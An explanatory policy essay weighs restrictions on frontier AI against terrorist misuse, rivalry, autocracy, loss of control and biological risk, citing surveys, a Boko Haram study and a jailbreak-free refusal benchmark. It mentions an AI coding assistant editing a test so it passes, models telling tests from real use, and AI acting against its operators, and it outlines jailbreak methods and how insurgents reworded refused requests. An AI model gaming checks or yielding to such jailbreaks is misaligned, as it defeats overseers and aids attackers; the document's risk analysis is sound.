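# Weighing terrorist misuse of AI against rivalry, autocracy, loss of control and biological risk

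## Five risks and where restrictions can be placed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, correct a computer program and explain a chemistry paper. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and sell access to them. By late 2025, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises research on their capabilities and risks.

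A government that wants to keep a frontier model from the few potential users who are terrorists can intervene at several points, from the sale of computer chips to the sale of laboratory supplies. Nearly every intervention also affects the country's standing against a rival state, the power of its own officials, the way developers run their systems, or the work of biologists.

### The five risks

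The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, treats risk as a function of threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where things can fail) and consequence (how bad the result is). The five risks differ most in who acts.

Terrorist misuse is the danger that a group or lone attacker uses AI to prepare or carry out an attack. This danger depends on what widely available models can do. A weaker model that anybody can open in a browser may therefore help terrorists more than a brilliant one that never leaves the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists briefing contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a small number of actors controlled. AI spreads quickly across states, firms and non-state groups, and each step lowers the barrier to entry.

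Rivalry is the danger of losing ground to a competing state, and it depends on who is ahead. How much a safety rule weakens a country's position depends on whether its rival has a similar rule and how large the lead was to begin with. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, observe that fear of losing an edge may keep countries from regulating their own chip industries at all.

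Autocratic risk is the danger that AI helps a government or faction, foreign or domestic, to seize or entrench unaccountable power. The risk depends mainly on who holds the systems and who checks them. Facial recognition is a familiar example. By 2023 US police had run nearly a million searches with software from a single company, Clearview AI. Whether those searches are ordinary policing or something worse depends largely on whether a court, a legislature or a newspaper can find out about them and stop them.

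Some researchers also worry that an individual or small group could gain power by tampering with a highly capable model and covertly influencing its behaviour, though Bengio and colleagues report that others expect security measures to prevent this. Restrictions themselves can add to autocratic risk, because somebody has to enforce them. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of officials who have broad authority to cut companies off from computing power and use that authority against firms the governing party dislikes.

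Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot reliably stop. In a mild, everyday version of the problem, a coding assistant told to make a failing test pass edits the test instead, though nobody intended harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal.

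The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how developers build and run it. The most severe cases, in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, would require all three of the following conditions: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. The environment includes what the system can access and what its operators permit it to do. For example, a system with access to cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A model can cause problems even before its public release, while only its developers are using it.

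Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones they assessed.

Biological misuse is the use of AI to make, alter or spread harmful organisms or toxins. It overlaps with terrorist misuse because terrorists might attempt it, but so might a state weapons programme or a criminal planning extortion. A careless researcher can also cause harm without intending to. Legitimate and dangerous work are often very similar in this field. In one early demonstration, researchers took a tool for designing less toxic molecules and, with trivial changes, used it to design more toxic ones. Biological misuse depends on materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Policymakers often group biological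 weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond what they could do without it, so it depends on what the person can already do. To measure it, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only an internet connection. A high test score is weaker evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, which shows that the model can give good advice on paper but not how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. To study that, researchers often have to use harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic study could break national security law or weapons treaties.

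### From chips to the physical world

Frontier models need specialised chips, which very few firms make. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the sole supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Because there are so few suppliers, governments can restrict access through export controls, which limit sales to particular countries or buyers. They can also require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check who their customers are, much as banks do. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once. These measures are imprecise, though, because withholding chips can hinder cancer research as well as weapons research.

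Training comes next, in two stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, images and other data through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples and feedback, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. The resulting file of weights is valuable because anyone who has it and enough computing power can run the model.

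A developer can pause training voluntarily. A government could order a pause, cap the computing power used to train a model, or require a licence for training runs above a compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which legal duties begin. Developers can also leave hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data, which weakens one capability while letting the rest of the project go ahead.

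A developer may already be using a new model to write code or help with research on the next one before anyone outside the company sees it. Outsiders know little about this internal use. The natural restrictions are to give the model few passwords, run it in a closed-off workspace (a sandbox) and have somebody check its work. The developer applies these restrictions and decides day to day what the model may access. Legislators can ask for information about what happens, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

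Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Developers do this, as do outside organisations such as METR and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A test restricts nothing unless a decision depends on its result. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help with biological or chemical weapons. Regulators could likewise make release conditional on a test. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

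Then the developer decides whether and how to release the model. Users reach a closed model only through its provider, who can monitor, limit or withdraw their access. Developers publish open-weight models as files. Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter those files, and nobody can recall them. Open weights bring large benefits to researchers and businesses, especially those with little money, but they also let people use a model where no provider can see what they are doing.

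At this point, a developer can withhold or delay a model, keep the weights private, or give certain capabilities only to vetted users (trusted access). A government with the legal authority can require any of these.

Once the public has access to a model, much depends on safeguards, the measures that make the model or its provider refuse, block or detect harmful requests. For a closed model, these include training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing suspicious accounts. Companies that build products on the model can add further checks. Criminal law and civil liability also apply to users, usually after the harm has occurred.

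A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. People have jailbroken models by writing a request in Morse code, by asking in a language that was rare in the training data, and by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of jailbreaks was falling but still relatively high. Providers therefore layer several safeguards, and they can repair a closed model's defences when someone finds a weakness. Someone running an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because they may be able to remove the safeguards.

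Finally, restrictions can be placed in the physical world, where an attacker who wants to build a weapon needs ingredients, equipment and perhaps a courier. Online marketplaces can verify who is buying sensitive goods, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments can require both. These checks apply regardless of which AI model the buyer consulted, if any. They do little against cyberattacks, where the equivalent measure is to find and repair vulnerable software before attackers exploit it.

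### Use restrictions and training restrictions

A use restriction limits who may use a trained model, what they may use it for, or when it may be released. A training restriction limits the making of models, through a pause, a cap on computing power or denial of chips. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a trade-off between acting early and acting late in the chain from training to use. Early measures require little knowledge of what particular users are doing, but they limit good and bad uses alike. Later measures can be far more selective, provided someone can monitor and judge actual uses. Whether governments should favour use restrictions against terrorism is a separate question.

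Some measures restrict both training and running models. Denying chips to a country, for example, is by definition a training restriction, but developers also need chips to run models, so the country has less capacity to serve the models it already has.

Securing a model's weights is a restriction on use, because it limits who can use the finished model without stopping anyone from making one. Every other restriction on a closed model depends on this security, since a thief who copies the weights has, in effect, a private open-weight model. Even good security doesn't fully protect against copying. Developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so transfer some of its abilities without access to its weights.

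A ban on releasing weights is a use restriction too, since the model already exists and the ban concerns who may have it. But it affects training as well, because developers who could have built on published weights must start further back. Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that withholds them can still publish them later.

Limits on a developer's internal use of a model count as use restrictions, even though no member of the public is involved. They come closest to training restrictions when the model is used to help build its successor, because barring that use may delay the next model.

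The table sets out where each risk mainly arises.

| Stage | Who can apply a restriction | Risks that arise there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies | Rivalry; autocratic risk if officials abuse control over computing |
| Training | Developers, governments | Rivalry; loss of control; autocratic risk through tampering |
| Internal use | Developers, under any legal duties | Loss of control; autocratic risk; rivalry if a foreign state steals the weights |
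| Evaluation | Developers, outside testers, public institutes | Loss of control and biological misuse, if tests miss a capability |
| Release | Developers, governments | Terrorism; biological misuse; rivalry |
| Public use | Providers, companies building on the model, courts | Terrorism; biological misuse; autocratic risk through surveillance |
| Physical world | Marketplaces, DNA synthesis companies, governments | Terrorism; biological misuse |

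## The argument for restricting use rather than training

The case for keeping frontier models from terrorists by limiting access, while leaving training alone, has four premises:

1. Terrorists use models that other people train.
2. Limits on access to those models therefore reach terrorists.
3. Limits on training slow the country that imposes them, and may hand a lead to a rival or an autocracy.
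4. Limits on access prevent more harm than they cause.

The conclusion is only that governments should restrict access first, so someone can accept all four premises and still want to limit training later, or for a reason other than terrorism.

### What each premise requires

Premise 1 looks safe, because no terrorist group has come close to assembling the chips needed to train a frontier model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security, argues that AI could supply the expertise terrorist groups lack. It gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. But Aum made its sarin without any AI, so cutting a group off from models doesn't necessarily stop it. If models add little to what terrorists could already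 do, the premise is true but unimportant. The way to test how much models add is to look at how terrorists have used commercial chatbots.

Premise 2 fits the way people usually classify the threat. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats CBRN attacks as intentional acts by people who misuse a capable model, and lists know-your-customer checks, in which the provider verifies who its users are, among the measures suited to intentional harms. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might work in biology. A virologist could get help with a dangerous pathogen after proving that she needs it, while a new anonymous account would be refused. The provider could close the account of anyone who kept trying jailbreaks, and the identity check would make it harder for that person to return under another name.

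However, premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1 alone. It also requires that the provider can tell a terrorist from a student, and that the terrorist can't use another model instead. Safeguards against biological misuse test the first condition. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, tests the second, which depends heavily on how many months open models lag behind closed ones. US–China talks on terrorist misuse test whether limits can extend beyond one country's companies.

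Premise 3 combines the near-truism that a pause slows whoever pauses with a forecast of what rivals will do. US chip export controls on China provide some evidence on whether a lead matters.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, and would continue itself. This is a good objection to an unverified pause but a weaker one to a verified pause. The same paper proposes tools that might help with verification, including tamper-evident cameras in data centres, chips that report their location, and AI inspectors that check a rival's code without revealing it. The paper concedes that the inspectors are speculative. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 test premise 3 at the scale of a single company.

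Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. An access limit could apply to every terrorist and still do more harm than it prevented. For instance, officials might use it against companies they dislike. The US export order on Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, tests this premise, as does Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

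Access limits can also keep useful tools from defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues propose letting a technology spread where it helps defenders more than attackers, and limiting it where it helps attackers more and the harm could grow to catastrophic scale. They put biology and critical infrastructure in the second group. A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, so its makers can repair a flaw soon after someone finds it, but the software in a power station may go unrepaired for years, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do with a general-purpose model, which helps both browser makers and power station attackers.

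None of the four premises concerns loss of control, and a limit on public access does nothing about an accident during a developer's internal use. Someone who worries most about loss of control can therefore agree with every premise and still think governments should restrict training first. Settling that disagreement requires weighing the risks against each other.

### The weighing as a formula

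A common way to compare policies that lower some risks and raise others is by expected loss:

L(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) × dᵢ(a)

Here *a* is a policy and *i* is one of the risks. The probability that harm *i* happens within a given period under that policy is pᵢ(a), and the damage if it does is dᵢ(a). The best policy is the one with the lowest total when probability is multiplied by damage for each risk and the results are added up.

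The figures in the following example are invented. They cover one year, and one unit of damage equals one serious conventional attack. The access limits halve both kinds of terrorism but raise the risk of autocracy by a fifth, because officials gain a say in who may use which model. Rivals keep training during the pause, which cuts terrorism by a quarter and loss of control by a fifth but raises the risk from rivalry by half.

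| Risk | Probability × damage | Expected loss now | With access limits | With a one-sided training pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional terrorism | 20% × 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Biological terrorism | 0.5% × 300 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Rivalry | 10% × 30 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Autocracy | 1% × 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Loss of control | 0.5% × 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 10.7 | 10.05 | 10.775 |
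| Net change | | | −0.65 | +0.075 |

On these numbers, access limits help and the pause does slight harm. Adopting both would give about −0.36 if their effects on terrorism multiply. That is better than the pause alone but worse than access limits alone.

Most of the benefit of access limits comes from reducing the risk of biological attacks. If the limits halved conventional terrorism but did nothing about biological attacks, they would prevent losses of 0.1 and cause losses of 0.2, so the country would be better off without them. A government that justifies access limits by citing car bombs and knife attacks is therefore relying on the weaker part of its case.

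Doubling the probability of loss of control to 1% a year is enough to reverse the ranking. The pause then reduces the expected damage from that risk by 2.0 instead of 1.0, and its net effect is −0.925, which is better than that of access limits. The two policies are equally good at a probability of about 0.86%, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the evidence puts the risk above or below that figure. Doubling the damage has the same effect as doubling the probability, since only their product matters. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be far more than a thousand times as bad as a conventional attack will therefore favour the pause at much lower probabilities.

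The behaviour of rivals matters even more. If they pause too, so that the risk from rivalry doesn't rise, the pause gives −1.425 on the original figures, more than twice the gain from access limits. Even if rivals cooperate only partly, the pause is still the better option as long as it raises the rivalry term by less than about 26%.

Access limits stop reducing terrorism once someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model. If that happens after four months, the limits work for only a third of the year, for a benefit of about 0.28, while the vetting system continues for all twelve months and does 0.2 of harm. The net gain is then only about 0.08. The limits would do more harm than good if the model appeared in less than about three months. If officials gave up their powers as soon as it appeared, the gain in the four-month case would be about 0.22, but a government that has just built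 a vetting system may not want to dismantle it.

The example also assumes that access limits don't affect rivalry, but companies that sell to fewer customers earn less to spend on the next model. If this lost revenue raised the rivalry term by about 22%, it would cancel the gain.

### How published strategies rank the risks

Hendrycks and colleagues give no such numbers. They name three threats (rival states, terrorists and loss of control) and propose a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

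Deterrence is meant for rival states. If one country tries to dominate the world with a vastly superior AI system, other countries have reason to stop it, because they are threatened whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training, attack its computers or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. A country that expects this response has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

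Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists, who are less likely to be deterred by threats. It consists of tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models the public uses. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Competitiveness means strengthening the country itself, through measures such as making chips at home, securing supplies of drones and easing immigration for foreign AI scientists.

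The paper's advice on securing model weights implies that it would be worse for a terrorist to have the most dangerous models than for a rival state to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection good enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group but not the most capable states. Keeping out those states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most US AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that publishing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

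The strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose restrains training as well as use, although it looks like support for restricting use first. Their table of options has "Pause AI" at the high-control extreme and unrestricted acceleration at the low one, and they recommend the middle. But sabotaging a rival's training run is a training restriction imposed by force, and they expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. They also advise against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people, and think that attempting one at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. The paper is better read as an argument against voluntary pauses than as an argument for leaving training unrestricted.

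Hendrycks and colleagues also offer a different way to decide, which is to set a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tolerate about that much risk of losing control of AI, and fear that competition will push them to accept more than 10%. The invented 0.5% in the example above is more than 1,600 times Compton's limit, and the pause would reduce it only to 0.4%. Neither policy is acceptable under such a limit, however low its expected loss.

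The risk of autocracy gets little attention in the paper. It isn't one of the three threats, and comes up mainly as a possible result of one state gaining a monopoly on advanced AI and using it for mass surveillance. Other experts rank this risk much higher.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

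For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The experts did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new measures, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

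| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within this table means very little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the margins of error on the percentages are wide (15.1 to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1 to 24.8% for power centralisation). Power centralisation's presence in the top group is more informative. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, the two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (picked by 26.8%) and power centralisation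 (23.5%). A government that took these answers seriously would want a good reason before fighting terrorism with measures that concentrate power.

The survey's categories don't match the five risks neatly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a lone attacker with a chatbot and a state's autonomous weapons programme, so it can't give a separate figure for terrorism. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of wealth as well as unaccountable rule.

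The mismatch over rivalry matters most for premise 3. "Competitive dynamics" means the danger that companies or states in a race will release unsafe systems, whereas premise 3 is about the danger of losing the race. A pause that makes a country more likely to lose might also make everybody less reckless. An expert who gave competitive dynamics a high score may have been worried about the recklessness that fear of a rival encourages.

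The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their peers, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35%, although one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, and don't claim that the figures match real-world frequencies.

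Even if the percentages were accurate, they wouldn't be enough to choose between restricting use and restricting training. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts which measures would work, and they kept "pragmatic" deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined identity checks and another a cap on computing power. The drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore shows that the experts think some measures would help, but not which ones.

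### Estimating harms that have never happened

The experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. Some people think such probabilities are close to meaningless. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful version of this objection. It also treats expected loss as the frequency of an event multiplied by its average severity, but it argues that harms can't be added up unless they have first been identified.

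Regulators mostly know what kinds of harm a new medicine could cause. They may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly how much harm it does. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that regulators of frontier AI are in a worse position, because nobody has thought of some of the events that matter. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that God alone knows.

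An analyst who relies on the historical record will tend to underestimate the total. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, she notices only a fraction π of the risk that systematic imagining would uncover, so she misses (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is the frequency of the imagined events and ξ is their average severity. To use invented numbers again, if those events had an expected loss of 2.0 and she noticed a quarter of it, she would miss 1.5, which is as much as the entire biological term in the worked example.

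They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results and commission the next scenario. Something similar already exists for terrorism. In 2024 a US government insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, an attack that has never happened. The questions covered damaged property, interrupted business and claims by injured workers.

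The two groups work separately because a vivid story about the end of the world tends to feel more probable than it is. An underwriter who had no part in writing the story can give it a probability near zero. Carpenter and colleagues warn against imposing the harshest rules just because somebody has imagined a horrific outcome.

The proposal has problems, several of which its proponents raise themselves. Nobody can check an estimate for an event that never occurs. Attackers could read the published scenarios. An AI system working against its operators might choose the harms that nobody had written down. Catastrophes tend to set one another off, but the basic model treats them as independent. However many scenarios people write, they will miss some possibilities.

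The usual reply to this objection is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. If a legislature accepts every other number in the worked example and chooses access limits over a pause because they do more good, it is acting as if the yearly chance of losing control were below 0.86%. Declining to write the figure down doesn't change this, and it makes the assumption harder to challenge. Carpenter and colleagues come close to this view when they write that, even under light regulation, the task of quantifying risk "will fall inevitably on firms, regulators, or both".

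The reply is correct, but a choice of policy gives much less information than an estimate. It implies only that the policymaker puts the probability of loss of control above or below some threshold, which depends on all the other numbers. A legislature might also have chosen access limits because a court would have struck down a pause, in which case its choice is not evidence of what it thinks about loss of control.

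The reply also doesn't supply the unimagined harms missing from the list. A harm affects the comparison between two policies only if it is more likely under one than the other, and that is probably true of these. Leaving them out understates the value of slowing down if they come mainly from models more capable than today's, and the danger of a one-sided pause if they come mainly from a rival's models.

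It is still more useful to ask where the threshold between access limits and a pause lies than to ask for an exact probability. An official may not know whether the yearly chance of losing control is 0.1% or 0.3%, but given the example's other figures, access limits are better either way. If the plausible range is 0.1% to 5%, the official learns that the choice depends on a number nobody can yet estimate precisely.

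## Terrorists' use of commercial chatbots

Terrorists use AI models that other people have trained. Interviews with former insurgents, police investigations and messages in extremist channels all support this claim, which is part of the argument for restricting access. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots make terrorists more capable, because they rarely show what the attackers could have done without one.

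### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where Boko Haram's insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. The University of Cambridge published her report in July 2026 under the title *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a quote from a former commander.

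The interviewees named the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former members of both of Boko Haram's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State, described specialist AI units that worked behind the front line. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, these units put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions up.

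Foreign jihadists brought much of the expertise. Former members of the Islamic State faction said that foreign operatives visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and that 30 to 50 people attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and taught jailbreaking. Members of the other faction said they had learned from different contacts. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading through the channels that armed groups already used to share weapons skills and drone tactics.

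Former members described using chatbots before, during and after attacks. They asked for help identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons, improving explosives and planning raids, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One man recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group learned from AI that a much smaller force sometimes works better.

It is hard to know how much of this to believe. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times reviewed the full report in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* and found that it contains no forensic evidence or platform records linking the group to any of the six products. The report also doesn't indicate whether Juelich asked the companies for comment. She acknowledges that she couldn't corroborate several claims because the group is secretive and its active members are hard to reach.

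The two factions are rivals and learned from different people, so their similar accounts are unlikely to be pure invention. But their agreement that AI units existed is weak evidence of how much the units achieved. The man who credited AI with the switch to smaller forces can't know whether his commanders would have drawn the same lesson from 60 deaths without AI. Juelich reports that former members believed AI made them more effective, but she doesn't claim to have measured an improvement or found an attack that would have been impossible without it.

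The accounts also concern models that newer ones have replaced. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* dates the last one to mid-2025. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would work against current safeguards.

Despite these weaknesses, the study weakens the case for simple versions of premise 2, the claim that limits on access reach terrorists. Former members treated a refusal as a nuisance and reworded the request, asked a trainer for help or moved to another account. Identity checks might not have stopped them, because supporters outside Nigeria helped to manage the accounts, and a check might have found only someone with a clean record and a valid bank card. However, when one unit asks questions for a whole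 faction, the questions probably leave a more suspicious record than they would if they were spread across hundreds of phones. A provider that looks at patterns across accounts is more likely to notice that record than one that judges each message alone.

The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers believe a Malian affiliate of al-Qaeda has used AI to help modify drones. It also describes Telegram channels where supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups swap prompts and share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. None of this shows how much AI helped them.

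### Counting plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works with governments and technology companies, keeps a tracker of cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass ...". Its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the tracker holds more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

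That wording covers more than terrorism in the usual sense, since a school attacker with no political aim could count under "mass violence". It also doesn't require the assistance to have made any difference, so the 70 deaths are all those in attacks where somebody used AI, including any that would have happened if the attacker had had only a search engine.

The cases vary widely. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. At the other end of the scale, a 16-year-old carried out a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. The alleged help in the Finnish case included a map of a school, according to *Southport Inquiry*, an account by the news aggregator HeadTopics of a British public inquiry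 into the murder of three girls in 2024. A map might be useful to an attacker, but it is a stretch to call it uplift because pupils already see the building's layout every day.

Some cases rest on allegations that nobody outside the investigation can assess. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the "potential planning", but most details remain secret.

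Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, told the Southport inquiry that he wasn't surprised that ChatGPT appeared so often, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. The point is self-serving but sound. When hundreds of millions of people use a product every week, some of them will be planning violence, and many of those will ask it about their plans. We would expect a list like this one even if chatbots were no more useful to attackers than search engines.

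The tracker is also incomplete. Cases become public only after an arrest, an attack or a leak, often many months later, and plotters who are never caught don't appear at all. The figure of 30 is therefore a reasonable minimum for how often attackers have used AI, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often AI has helped them succeed.

How well access limits work also depends on how a provider responds to warning signs. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a user's account after repeated questions about gun violence, but judged there was no sign of credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. The user later killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. How closely providers should monitor their users is a separate dispute.

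### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Interviews and criminal cases show what chatbots gave some attackers, but not how often chatbots refuse such requests. Tech Against Terrorism built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure this and published pilot results on 1 July 2026. The testers sent 27 models almost 2,500 requests based on ways that terrorists might use AI. Each request was a single message in English, and the testers used no jailbreaks, follow-up questions or retries after a refusal.

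The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the material, which the testers call hedged compliance. The testers judged that about a third of all responses, or roughly three-quarters of those that weren't outright refusals, gave an attacker usable uplift.

To judge uplift, the testers compared each answer with the results of an automated web search and graded the difference. The search gathered what a competent person could have found from public sources in a similar time. This comparison is a serious attempt to answer the common objection that everything dangerous is already on the internet. On CBRN and explosive topics combined, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the public sources, and nine gave accurate and detailed instructions. Because these figures include explosives, they don't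 show that nine models can help somebody make a biological weapon.

The most useful result for policy is that models' compliance varied with the user's stated purpose. The testers wrote versions of the same request, with identical technical content, in which the user declared a harmful aim, gave no aim, or claimed to be doing research. Models complied with 17% of the requests that declared a harmful aim and 42% of those framed as research.

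A model may reasonably help more readily when users say they are researchers, because real researchers ask these questions and refusing them all would hinder their work. But the model cannot check the claim, so a safeguard that depends on it mainly stops attackers who do not lie about their purpose. Training the model to refuse more often would stop more attackers but also more researchers. To tell the two groups apart, a provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as the proof of identity and employment that trusted access schemes require.

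Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security and some kinds of planning. Developers seem to have prepared for the questions that sound most like terrorism, which are not necessarily the ones terrorists ask most. They could easily miss questions like those the Boko Haram interviewees asked about repairs and tactics.

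Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked above only two others, whose safeguards third parties had deliberately removed. These modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The headline uplift rate of one-third needs careful interpretation because the models sampled don't resemble those the public uses. Only four of the 27 were closed, while most of the chatbots that Boko Haram's former members named are closed. If every model received the same number of requests, the closed ones supplied about 15% of the responses. The overall rate could then be one-third even if the closed models had given no uplift, provided that the other 23 averaged 39%. There is no reason to think the closed models did that well, but their rate can't be determined from the overall figure.

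On the same assumption, leaving out the two stripped models would lower the uplift rate only from about 33% to about 28%.

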